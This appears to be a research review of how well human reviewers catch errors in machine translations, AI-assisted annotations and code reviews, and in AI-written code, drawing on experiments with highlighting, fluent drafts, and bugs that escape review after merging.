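Scourneau and De Faria Pires made a closer comparison by having GPT-5.0 translate the same English newspaper editorial, about the future of the European Union, into French twice. One prompt simply asked for a translation, and the other asked for varied, natural French without constructions copied from English. Twelve master's students were each randomly assigned one of the two drafts and told to do a full post-edit in 110 minutes. Two experienced translators, who had already agreed on the errors in each draft, then judged how the students handled those errors.

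| | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors than the plain version, but after post-editing it had nearly as many uncorrected errors, about 20 on average compared with 21 or 22. The annotators also considered some of the errors in the idiomatic draft more serious.

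Most of the difference came from errors that students didn't touch. They tried to fix 51% of the errors in the plain draft and fully corrected 60% of those. With the idiomatic draft they tried to fix only 29% and corrected about half of those. If students usually try to fix the errors they notice, fluency affected noticing more than repairing.

The editorial mentioned a war "that has horrified European populations". In the idiomatic French, the war had deeply shocked *les opinions publiques* (public opinion), and "European" was missing. Three of the six students didn't put it back, although they could consult the English.

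Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that students trusted the fluent draft too much, or that their attention slipped because there was less to change. But the types of error may have differed too, as in Yamada's experiments. The plain draft had more sentence structures copied from English, and native French speakers can spot many of these without looking at the source. These easy errors would raise the plain draft's correction rate even if students read both drafts equally carefully. Scourneau and De Faria Pires don't report separate rates for errors of meaning and errors of language. Experimenters could test these explanations by planting the same content errors in a clumsy and a fluent version of one text.

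Some evidence from people who aren't translators suggests that clumsy wording makes readers wary. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors became less willing to use the translation tool again after seeing a clumsy but harmless translation. Their willingness was not significantly different after a mistranslation that affected the meaning they needed. A mistranslation that didn't affect the task didn't reduce their willingness in this way. If editors react similarly, they would be less wary of a fluent draft.

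The students in the editorial experiment had plenty of training in translation but little in post-editing, and only six worked on each draft. Scourneau and De Faria Pires leave open whether more experience would help. The more literal draft took more editing, but students also found more of its errors. This is a reason to be careful about asking a language model for more natural prose when someone has to check it afterwards.

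### Translators compared with subject experts

An editor may understand the original and still not know the correct technical term in the other language. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared translators with experts in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Both groups edited French machine translations of English research abstracts from that field, and the researchers annotated the 24 abstracts that both had edited.

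| | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Machine errors left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |
| All errors in the edited texts | 131 | 190 |

The experts corrected 72% of the machine's errors and the translators 54%. As with the students and the idiomatic draft, most of the difference was in how many errors people changed at all, rightly or wrongly. The experts changed 81% of the errors and got 89% of those changes right, while the translators changed 63% and got 85% right.

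Terminology explains part of this. The raw translations had between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. The experts left 1.6 per text and the translators 2.6. A translator can see from the English abstract which concept the author means, but knowing what French researchers call it takes knowledge of the field. Minder and colleagues also point out that translators learn to make only necessary changes when they post-edit, so they may have left some doubtful phrases alone on purpose.

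The experts preserved the content of the English less well than the translators did. Omissions and overly literal translations were among the experts' five most frequent errors but not among the translators'. Minder and colleagues conclude that the translators' texts were more faithful to the meaning of the source, while the experts' had better language and terminology.

This conclusion seems to rest on the proportion of each group's errors that concerned content. The experts left fewer errors overall, so a higher proportion doesn't necessarily mean a higher number. The experts would have left more content errors than the translators only if their proportion was at least 1.45 times as high.

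Minder and colleagues also encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers. An author who knows what a study found may improve on the English instead of translating it, and an annotator comparing the two texts would mark the result as unfaithful. Abstracts of other people's papers would have been a better test of subject knowledge. In an earlier comparison by Temizöz, which Koponen and Salmi summarise, experts instead made mostly language errors.

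There were 16 experts but only four translators, and the translator group could include linguists, students and lecturers. All the critical errors in the edited texts were in one translator's version of one abstract. The drafts came from commercial neural systems (DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation) rather than general-purpose language models.

DeepL's drafts scored highest before editing, but Systran's scored higher than DeepL's afterwards, at 89.7 out of 100 against 84.5. Only about a tenth of Systran's errors concerned content, compared with a quarter of DeepL's. If editors find language errors easier to correct, a draft with more errors in total can end up better after editing. Twenty-four abstracts are too few to establish this, but the formula for escaped errors would predict it.

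Minder and colleagues also scored the texts with COMET, the automatic metric whose score depends little on the original, and it barely reflected either group's improvements to the drafts. Across the whole collection, the COMET score rose by less than one point after editing. In the annotated texts, the score based on human annotation rose by 26 points for the experts and 16 for the translators.

### Unnecessary changes and new errors

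Editors who change more will correct more errors, but they will also change more things that were already right. Five students in Koponen and Salmi's study edited a 385-word text and were told to keep as much of the machine translation as possible, correcting only its meaning and grammar. Koponen and Salmi judged each edited word. Of 679 edits, 235 (about 34%) replaced something acceptable with something else acceptable. The paper also gives 38%, which is the same 235 as a share of the 620 correct edits.

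Many of these changes took time but did no harm. Finnish allows a fairly free word order and often doesn't need personal pronouns, so students could move words or delete pronouns without changing the meaning. But another 36 unnecessary edits introduced errors, most commonly through deletions. With the English in front of them, students also left 36 words that needed correcting. Twenty-four of these were language errors that didn't necessarily affect meaning, and four involved missing information.

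The student who edited the least missed more than half of all the corrections that were missed, while the student who edited the most also made the most changes that were both unnecessary and wrong. Advice to edit less could therefore prevent some new errors but leave more old ones. Koponen and Salmi used a strict test of necessity that counted making terms consistent between sentences as unnecessary, so the 34% figure would be too high for a full post-edit. They also summarise a larger study by de Almeida, in which post-editors failed to make essential changes in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced new errors in about 5%.

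These escaped errors matter less if people would make more errors translating the text themselves. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, compared trainees who post-edited with trainees who translated from scratch. At the beginning of their training, the post-editors averaged 7.87 accuracy errors and the translators 11.44 (section *The quality of the target texts (error numbers)*). The post-editors also averaged fewer errors overall, 22.17 against 27.09.

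At the end of the second year, 16 post-editors averaged 6.44 accuracy errors and 11 translators working from scratch averaged 8.32, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The post-editors averaged 2.05 fluency errors and the translators 4.91. The post-editors therefore made 58% fewer fluency errors but only 23% fewer accuracy errors. They made about three accuracy errors for every fluency error, compared with 1.7 for the translators. But when Nitzke's participants had the original, content errors made up a smaller share of the total after post-editing than after translation, so the shift toward accuracy errors may depend on the draft and the people editing it.

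## Pointing reviewers to suspect passages

Editors in the post-editing experiments left many errors untouched. A tool that highlights suspect words could lead editors to these errors, but it could also make them skim the unmarked text.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested highlighting with 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them edited machine translations of English biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half into Italian and half into Dutch, with the English in view. (The others edited the texts beforehand or marked errors afterwards.) For each language, three editors worked in each of four conditions:

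- No highlights.
- Human highlights, on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed.
- Trained-model highlights, on words that XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations, predicted to be wrong.
- Uncertainty highlights, on words the translation model itself was unsure of. The researchers ran it ten times with random parts switched off and measured how much its probability for each word varied.

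Sarti and colleagues first timed the editors so they could put a fast, an average and a slow one in each group. No type of highlight made editors consistently faster.

### Good highlights or mere suggestion

Italian editors who saw highlights changed 12% to 16% of the characters, compared with 5% for those who saw none. Dutch editors changed 9% to 11% with highlights and 14% without.

An editor may change a highlighted word because it is wrong, or only because the highlight raised a doubt. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues checked which words each set of highlights would have marked for the editors who saw none. If these editors still changed those words more often than the rest, the highlights must have marked real problems, since they couldn't have influenced the edits.

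Reviewers changed highlighted text more often than the rest. In Italian, they were six times as likely to change a character inside highlights made by people as outside them. The ratio was 3.5 for highlights from the trained model and 2.75 for those based on uncertainty, compared with 1.2 for random highlights. The Dutch ratios were lower, between 1.8 and 2.6, but still above the 1.1 for random highlights.

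The same projection shows how seeing the highlights affected people's editing. The figures below are shares of characters changed, and those for unhighlighted text are calculated from the paper's ratios.

| | Highlighted text, editors who saw the highlights | Highlighted text, editors who saw none | Unhighlighted text, editors who saw the highlights | Unhighlighted text, editors who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
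| Italian, human | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, trained model | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Dutch, human | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, trained model | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

Italian editors who saw highlights changed about twice as much of the highlighted text as those who didn't, and about three times as much of the rest, so they weren't ignoring unmarked passages. Dutch editors who saw highlights changed highlighted text at nearly the usual rate but changed a third to almost a half less of the unhighlighted text, so their edits became more concentrated on the highlights.

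The Dutch result is consistent with highlights drawing attention away from the rest of the text. But fewer changes don't necessarily mean more missed errors, since post-editors also make many unnecessary changes. The comparison also depends on three people. One of the Dutch editors without highlights changed 32% of the characters in the social media posts, and another 7%. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the languages, but the habits of a few individuals could explain it too.

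Counts of the remaining errors also suggest that individuals mattered a great deal. Other translators marked errors in a sample of 148 segments. These are the major accuracy errors, averaged over the three editors in each group:

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw translation | 26 | 32 |
| No highlights | 12 | 20 |
| Human highlights | 6 | 26 |
| Trained-model highlights | 22 | 20 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 30 | 14 |

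Editors given uncertainty highlights had the worst result in Italian and the best in Dutch. It's hard to see why the same method would help so much in one language and do harm in the other, so these differences probably reflect the editors more than the highlights. The Italian editors with uncertainty highlights did cut major style and language errors from 29 to 12, which made the text read better but no more accurate.

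### What happened to the planted errors

Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 critical errors in each language, such as wrong acronyms, swapped numbers and a deleted "no". Editors edited 44% of these errors without highlights, 63% with human highlights and 60% with either kind of automatic highlight. The paper describes this as 16–20% more errors, meaning percentage points, since the table shows gains of 16 to 19 points. In relative terms, editors with highlights edited over a third more of the errors than editors without them.

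Three of the 13 errors had no highlight from the trained model in either language. One was an addition. All six editors without highlights caught it, but only three of the six with trained-model highlights did. The other two were wrong acronyms. One editor caught the first without highlights, and two caught it with them. Nobody caught the second without highlights, and 25% did with them. On average, editors caught 39% of these three errors without highlights and 36% with them. For the ten errors that the trained model highlighted in at least one language, the rate rose from 45% to 67%.

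So the highlights helped editors catch the errors they marked, and editors caught the unhighlighted errors about as often as before. Three errors are too few to rule out neglect of unhighlighted text, and editors do seem to have neglected the addition. The human highlights missed only one error in both languages, the acronym that nobody caught unaided, and 58% of editors with human highlights still caught it. The same sentence had a second wrong acronym, which the human highlights marked in Dutch. The figures for the two acronyms are identical in every condition, so editors who checked one probably checked the other.

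The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, but editors still left 40% of them uncorrected. In one medical abstract, the draft dropped the "no" from the English phrase "no significant differences". Two of six editors with uncertainty highlights fixed this, compared with three of six without any highlights. The highlighted words looked fine, so editors could find the error only by checking the English.

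Most editors nevertheless said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They couldn't know what they would have missed, because nobody edited the same text both with and without highlights. Their irritation is still understandable, because they left most of the highlighted text unchanged. One called the highlights a distraction because they "often weren't actual mistakes". Some editors had noticed errors that weren't highlighted and went back to checking every sentence, which may be why editors didn't miss unhighlighted errors more often.

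### Starting from an AI-written code review

A written review directs attention more strongly than a highlight, because it also explains what is wrong. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary code review, in which a developer comments on a colleague's code, with review that starts from an AI's comments. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in six small programs, each available in Java and Python. Twenty-nine developers produced 72 reviews of these programs.

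A third of the reviews were written from scratch, a third started from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and a third started from a complete review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was generated automatically.

| | From nothing | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
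| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept most of its comments and added about five issues of their own. Each review covered about as many lines as one written from scratch, but different developers commented on more of the same lines. A second reviewer who is meant to catch what the first one missed therefore adds less if both start from the same AI review.

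Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that people found unaided 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues 1.6. ChatGPT's review led to more reports of minor issues but no more reports of the more serious, planted ones. It missed, for example, a bug that used base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal. Even so, most of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain rather than wrong.

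The starting review had no significant effect on time or confidence. Developers spent time reading and checking its comments, even when they were all correct. Those who had the complete review, and so reported nearly all the planted issues, felt hardly more confident than those who had found half.

The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero. But each condition had only 24 reviews, and the standard error is large enough that ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled those odds. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an AI review only after they have written their own.

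### Whether people still check what the tool leaves unmarked

Several experiments with professional translators suggest that they do. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) asked translators to mark errors in German machine translations, with or without GPT-4's marks already in place. The researchers also planted nonsense and deliberately left it unmarked. In their English illustration, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never."

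Translators given AI marks flagged 71% of this nonsense, compared with 56% for those without. But the translators without AI marks more often scored the spoiled version below the original, 86% of the time compared with 76%, so they apparently noticed nonsense that they didn't flag. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI marks made people more alert, but their attention didn't collapse either. After the AI had missed a planted error, translators accepted 73% of its suggestions in the next document, down from 84% in the one before.

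In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested subtler errors, the ones already present in news translations. Professional raters working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as two automatic systems did. When raters started from the automatic marks, they deleted about a quarter of them and added enough new ones to reach roughly 2.5 times the automatic count for Chinese to English and 2.8 times for English to German. That is about as many as they would have marked from scratch, so the incomplete marks don't seem to have stopped them from searching for more errors.

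The raters were less reliable at rejecting false marks. Riley and colleagues marked errors on words that no earlier rater had considered wrong, and raters kept 13% of these marks in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. A few raters kept many of the false marks, including one who kept 79% of those they saw.

Post-editors can also disregard a tool's overall rating of a translation. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), they saw automatic quality scores for several translations of the same text, but often overrode the scores and started from a language model's version.

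The clearest example of a reviewer missing what the tool missed comes from radiology. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes that an AI system had drawn around suspected abnormalities. When the AI had found the abnormality, all three did better with the boxes. When it had missed one, the accuracy of the radiologist who adopted 99% of the correct boxes fell from 67% without boxes to 17% with them. The other two, who adopted 83% and 85% of the correct boxes, became slightly more accurate on the missed cases, so an average over the three would hide how badly the first one did.

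A cue can affect both what reviewers notice and what they decide. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mark on a mammogram probably makes people search that area first and search the rest less. In one experiment, an incorrect mark also made people more likely to find a cancer and then call it benign. Looking longer doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), engineers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but didn't review it more thoroughly.

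Highlights can also mark what supports an answer instead of what might be wrong with it. In a user test for *HoT* (2025), such highlights helped people check answers about 15 seconds faster. People who saw the highlights correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make them believe an answer. A reviewer who sees that each part of an answer has a source may not check whether the answer uses the source correctly.

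People who aren't trained to look for errors can benefit from good highlights. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer questions about fictional company documents. Participants saw an AI-written summary answer and could open the documents. Accuracy was 78% without highlights, 84% when suspect sentences had a single colour, and 88% when one colour marked contradictions of the documents and another marked unsupported claims. Adding explanations to the two colours gave 87%, although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. They also opened the documents less often with explanations than with two colours alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

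In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of 20 new answers. Accuracy was 79% on those and 90% on the correctly labelled half. The two halves had different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. Still, 79% is about the accuracy people had without highlights in the main experiment. The participants knew that highlights could be wrong, and they could open the documents. Both may have limited the drop in accuracy.

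### When the tool and the reviewer miss the same errors

Suppose a tool flags a share f of the errors in a draft. Without the tool, reviewers would correct a share p of those errors and a share q of the others. With it, they correct p′ and q′. The overall correction rate then changes by

f(p′ − p) − (1 − f)(q − q′)

Highlighting suspect passages can help reviewers fix the flagged errors but lead them to neglect the rest. On the planted errors in *QE4PE*, the trained model's highlights produced a gain of 17 points from the first effect and a loss of less than one point from the second.

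The published averages from the code review experiment don't show whether ChatGPT's reviews discouraged developers from searching further, as Tufano and colleagues conclude, or had no effect. The reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers kept all of those and ended with 50%, they found only about 14% of the issues ChatGPT had missed. If unaided developers would have found half of those missed issues, the reviews lowered that rate from 50% to 14%. But ChatGPT may have found the easy issues, which developers would have spotted anyway. In that case, unaided developers might also have found only about 14% of the rest.

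A tool can therefore be accurate and still add little if it flags what reviewers already see. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot on code with known security flaws. Copilot commented mainly on coding style and typos, and often missed critical flaws, such as ones that let an attacker slip commands into a database query. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Tufano and colleagues summarise, existing review comments did help developers find particular types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

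Uncertainty highlights can miss a model's confident errors, and reviewers may well miss them too. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), uncertainty measured by comparing a model's repeated answers is lowest when the model confidently repeats the same false claim. Reviewers have little reason to suspect such errors, which are often fluent, and they may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. The planted errors in *QE4PE* are a poor test of this problem. The translation model's uncertainty exposed every one of them, probably because the model hadn't chosen those words. GPT-5 had a similar advantage in Kamei and colleagues' study, where it flagged all 104 false or unsupported sentences. It had also generated the material, with the errors inserted on purpose.

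The planted errors allow a rough check of how far the trained model missed the same errors as the editors. Eight of the 13 errors were easy, meaning that at least half of the unaided editors caught them. The other five, four wrong acronyms and a pair of swapped numbers, were hard, and at most one in six editors caught them. Counting the Italian and Dutch versions separately, the trained model highlighted 13 of the 16 easy errors but only three of the ten hard ones. The human highlights marked only one more of the hard errors, because they came from editors who tended to miss the same ones.

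## What code reviewers find and what they pass over

Code review tools direct attention even when they flag no suspected faults, because they show the reviewer the changed lines and leave out most of the program. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits the change for a colleague to read. Users of GitHub, a site that hosts many such programs, call this submission a pull request. If the colleague approves, someone merges the change into the program.

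For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people who reviewed code at Microsoft. The reviewers' tool listed the changed files, gave the author's description and highlighted the changes in each file. It didn't show the program running, the other files that rely on the changed ones, or the full requirements.

Suppose a change makes a search function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when it finds no results. The new line looks reasonable, but code in another file counts the items in the list and will now crash. The reviewer has to open the other file or run the program to discover this.

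Reviewers sometimes look further. Those at Microsoft tried running the code, emailed the author or, in 20% to 40% of cases, talked to the author in person. Familiarity with the code also helps. In a survey of 873 Microsoft programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which respondents mostly described as deeper and more detailed.

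Reviewers often can't find a bug by reading only the changed lines. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half before merging, and people had reported the other half afterwards. A language model judged that 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. In two large company repositories, the figure was only 23%. Finding the other bugs required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a test run.

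### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to read or modify. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, analysed nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. They separated functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from defects that make the code harder to understand or change. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, applied almost the same categories to the changes developers made during review in two projects, ConQAT and GROMACS.

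| | Findings or changes | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | 388 | 77% | 23% |
| Student reviews | 371 | 85% | 15% |
| ConQAT, random sample | 892 | 81% | 19% |
| ConQAT, most recent tasks | 361 | 75% | 25% |
| GROMACS | 216 | 69% | 31% |

The percentages for company and student reviews exclude false alarms. Both teams put doubtful cases in the functional category, so the classification probably doesn't exaggerate the share of maintainability findings. The students even had a checklist on which 22 of 34 items concerned functional defects, and 60% of the students said they used it.

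Beller and colleagues counted changes because a comment doesn't always lead to one. Depending on the sample, developers discarded 7% to 35% of reviewers' suggestions. Between 10% and 22% of the changes did not come from a written comment, and most of these seem to have been the author's own idea. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) adds that a useful comment may lead to an incomplete repair, or to a good one that somebody later reverses.

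This mix of findings differed from what programmers at Microsoft wanted from review. Of those programmers, 44% reviewed code mainly to find defects and 39% mainly to improve it. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments, 29% suggested improvements and only 14% concerned defects. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic, usually small slips such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it contains too few comments about defects if code authors tended to fix obvious bugs without replying.

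Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of understanding a change. Programmers rated finding defects as requiring more understanding than any other purpose of review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a reviewer can often comment on names or readability from the changed lines alone, but has to work out how the whole change behaves to find a functional defect. Some interviewees at Microsoft complained that colleagues missed real mistakes and commented on formatting because it was easy.

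### Why the mix of findings is not a correction rate

These studies might seem to show that reviewers overlook functional faults. They can't show that, because they counted what reviewers found and not what reviewers missed. In the notation used earlier, reviewers find n_i × c_i faults of type i, the number in the draft times the correction rate. The ratio of maintainability findings to functional findings is therefore

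(n_maintainability / n_functional) × (c_maintainability / c_functional)

If the code had three times as many maintainability faults as functional ones, and reviewers were equally likely to catch either type, they would find the two in a ratio of three to one. If it had nine times as many, the same ratio would mean that reviewers were three times as likely to catch a functional fault.

The code probably contained relatively few functional faults when it reached review, because the company's developers had already tried out their features and the students had run automated tests. Testing catches functional faults but not unclear names or tangled structure.

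Planting faults in code lets researchers measure the share that reviewers correct. But most of the faults planted in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues affected maintainability, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers miss functional faults more often than other kinds.

### Bugs traced back to reviewed changes

Researchers usually find faults that escaped review in real projects by working backwards from later bug fixes. A method called SZZ attributes each bug to the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered. If a reviewer had approved that change, the bug counts as one that review missed.

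*Why Did This Reviewed Code Crash?* (An, Khomh and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that 54% of reviewed changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, introduced bugs. This figure doesn't show what share of bugs the reviewers caught. If every change had ten bugs and reviewers removed nine of them, the figure would be 100%.

SZZ also traces bugs to the wrong change fairly often. If a developer reorganises code that already contains a bug, for example, SZZ can identify the reorganisation as the source because it was the last change to that code. A study of 116 bugs, summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Reproducibility and Credibility in Empirical Software Engineering* (2021), found four versions of the method "not very accurate". When Yang and colleagues had a language model check 1,168 of SZZ's links, it rejected 37% of them.

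Serious failures were much rarer than one might expect from the 54%. An and colleagues traced Firefox crashes between 2010 and 2015 and found that 2.9% of 41,890 issues contained reviewed patches implicated in a later crash. These patches tended to involve complex code that many other parts of the program depended on. Most of the crashes came from memory-handling mistakes or from code that didn't do what its author intended.

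Reviewers had spent more time on these patches than on others and discussed them more. They seem to have recognised that the code was difficult, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of the crashes. A display of changed lines is also worst at showing how a change affects distant code.

Evidence suggests that review also removes many bugs. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, found that unreviewed changes in three large open-source systems were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. Developers may have skipped review for particular kinds of change, so we can't attribute the whole difference to review.

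Yang and colleagues collected bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed. Claude Opus 5 reviewed each change as it stood before merging, with access to the rest of the project but no hint that there was a bug. Its five most important comments on each change covered 80% of the bugs people had caught and 64% of the bugs they had missed. The bugs people missed were harder for the AI too, but most could have been found before merging.

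Compared with AI reviewers, people were better at catching bugs that affected maintainability and worse at catching severe bugs and those that made a program unreliable. This fits the complaint that human reviewers favour easy comments, but the way the bugs were collected could also explain the pattern. A missed bug was included only if someone later reported and fixed it. People are likely to report crashes and put up with minor faults, so the minor faults that reviewers missed would rarely have been counted.

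For the same reason, the paper's figure of 50% for bugs caught by humans alone doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bugs. Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs.

### AI-written code after merging

Many changes written by coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) get no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The rate depends heavily on the project. In the five repositories in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on 89% of agents' pull requests and 95% of humans' pull requests.

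When people do comment on agents' code, they may concentrate on different faults. In a study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues summarise, the most common theme was whether the code worked correctly, whereas older research found that maintainability dominates. Reviewers may be more suspicious of an agent's logic, or agents may make more functional mistakes than people who have tested their own work. The mix of comments doesn't show which explanation is right.

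Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for errors that remained after merging. They checked whether merged pull requests from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025 were fixed by another pull request within 30 days. They used a language model, tested against human judgements, to classify whether each later change corrected the earlier one. Later changes corrected 3.7% of the agents' pull requests and 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

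These percentages understate the share of changes with escaped errors, since they include only errors that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. The comparison between agents and people may also be distorted. The agent that wrote the change also made the fix in about 70% of fixes to agents' changes, and a developer who can ask an agent for a fix may correct small faults that others would leave.

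Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months, ending in May 2026. Bug fixes changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines within 180 days of merging. After adjusting for differences between repositories and file types, the rate was 51% higher for agent-written lines, though the confidence interval was wide (6% to 116%).

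Xia and Miller also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each merged change. Agents introduced 1.51 times as many serious findings per line of code as people did. Scanners raise false alarms, and this one would miss any weakness its rules don't cover. Developers did not later make security fixes significantly more often in agents' code than in people's, perhaps because some of the scanner's findings were harmless or nobody had dealt with them yet.

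Both studies measured errors that remained when the code was merged, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. Agents' code could need more fixes because the drafts contained more errors or because reviewers corrected a smaller share of them. To separate these causes, researchers would need to count the errors before review as well.

There is weak evidence that review makes a difference. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' lines were later changed at a higher rate relative to human lines. This relative rate rose by about 6% for every ten percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. But the measure included changes of every kind, even new features. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined also explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

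Acceptance rates and review times are even less informative about errors. Xia and Miller cite a study in which developers merged more than 80% of the pull requests made with Claude Code, a coding agent, and fewer than half needed further human revision. An accepted change may still contain bugs, and people also reject changes for reasons other than bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues summarise research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. They also note that agents' pull requests are typically completed within minutes to hours. A quick approval could mean the reviewer barely looked, or that the change was small and easy to check.

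When they were merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked much like the others. But within a repository, pull requests with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A long revision history may therefore be a better reason for a second look than anything in the finished code.

### When the tests pass but maintainers object

Automated tests are another kind of partial check. They check whether a program behaves as the test's author expected, but not whether people can understand and maintain the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied what such tests miss.

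For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a solution works. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to approve each one or request changes.

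METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Maintainers' standards evidently vary, so METR divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in maintainer review than on the tests.

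Maintainers rejected some patches for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something else in the program or didn't solve the original problem. The tests had missed these functional faults, and the maintainers found them by reading. This is good evidence that reviewers can catch some errors of behaviour that tests miss.

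The circumstances favoured the reviewers. They knew their own projects well, and the human-written solutions to these problems changed only about 17 lines on average, compared with 189 for the typical change in Yang and colleagues' open-source collection. METR had previously compared tests with reviews by its own staff on 18 much larger tasks, but it considers the newer study more reliable because it used real maintainers, more tasks and more models.

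METR's result covers errors in the drafts, not errors left after review. Maintainers looked at each patch once, and the AI couldn't respond to their comments as a human developer would. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the reasons maintainers rejected patches had already changed between models. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them but had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

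### Faults that escape both tests and reviewers

Tests and reviewers make up for each other's gaps only to the extent that they catch different faults. Suppose tests catch 70 of 100 functional faults and reviewers working alone would catch 50. If reviewers find half of the faults that tests catch and half of those that tests miss, 15 faults escape both. If reviewers find only faults that tests also catch, 30 escape, and the review adds nothing to functional correctness.

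METR's maintainers, who reviewed small patches, did better than that second case, since they rejected some for functional faults that the tests had missed. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one problem. These rejections don't prove that they found the faults that made the tests fail, because they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches.

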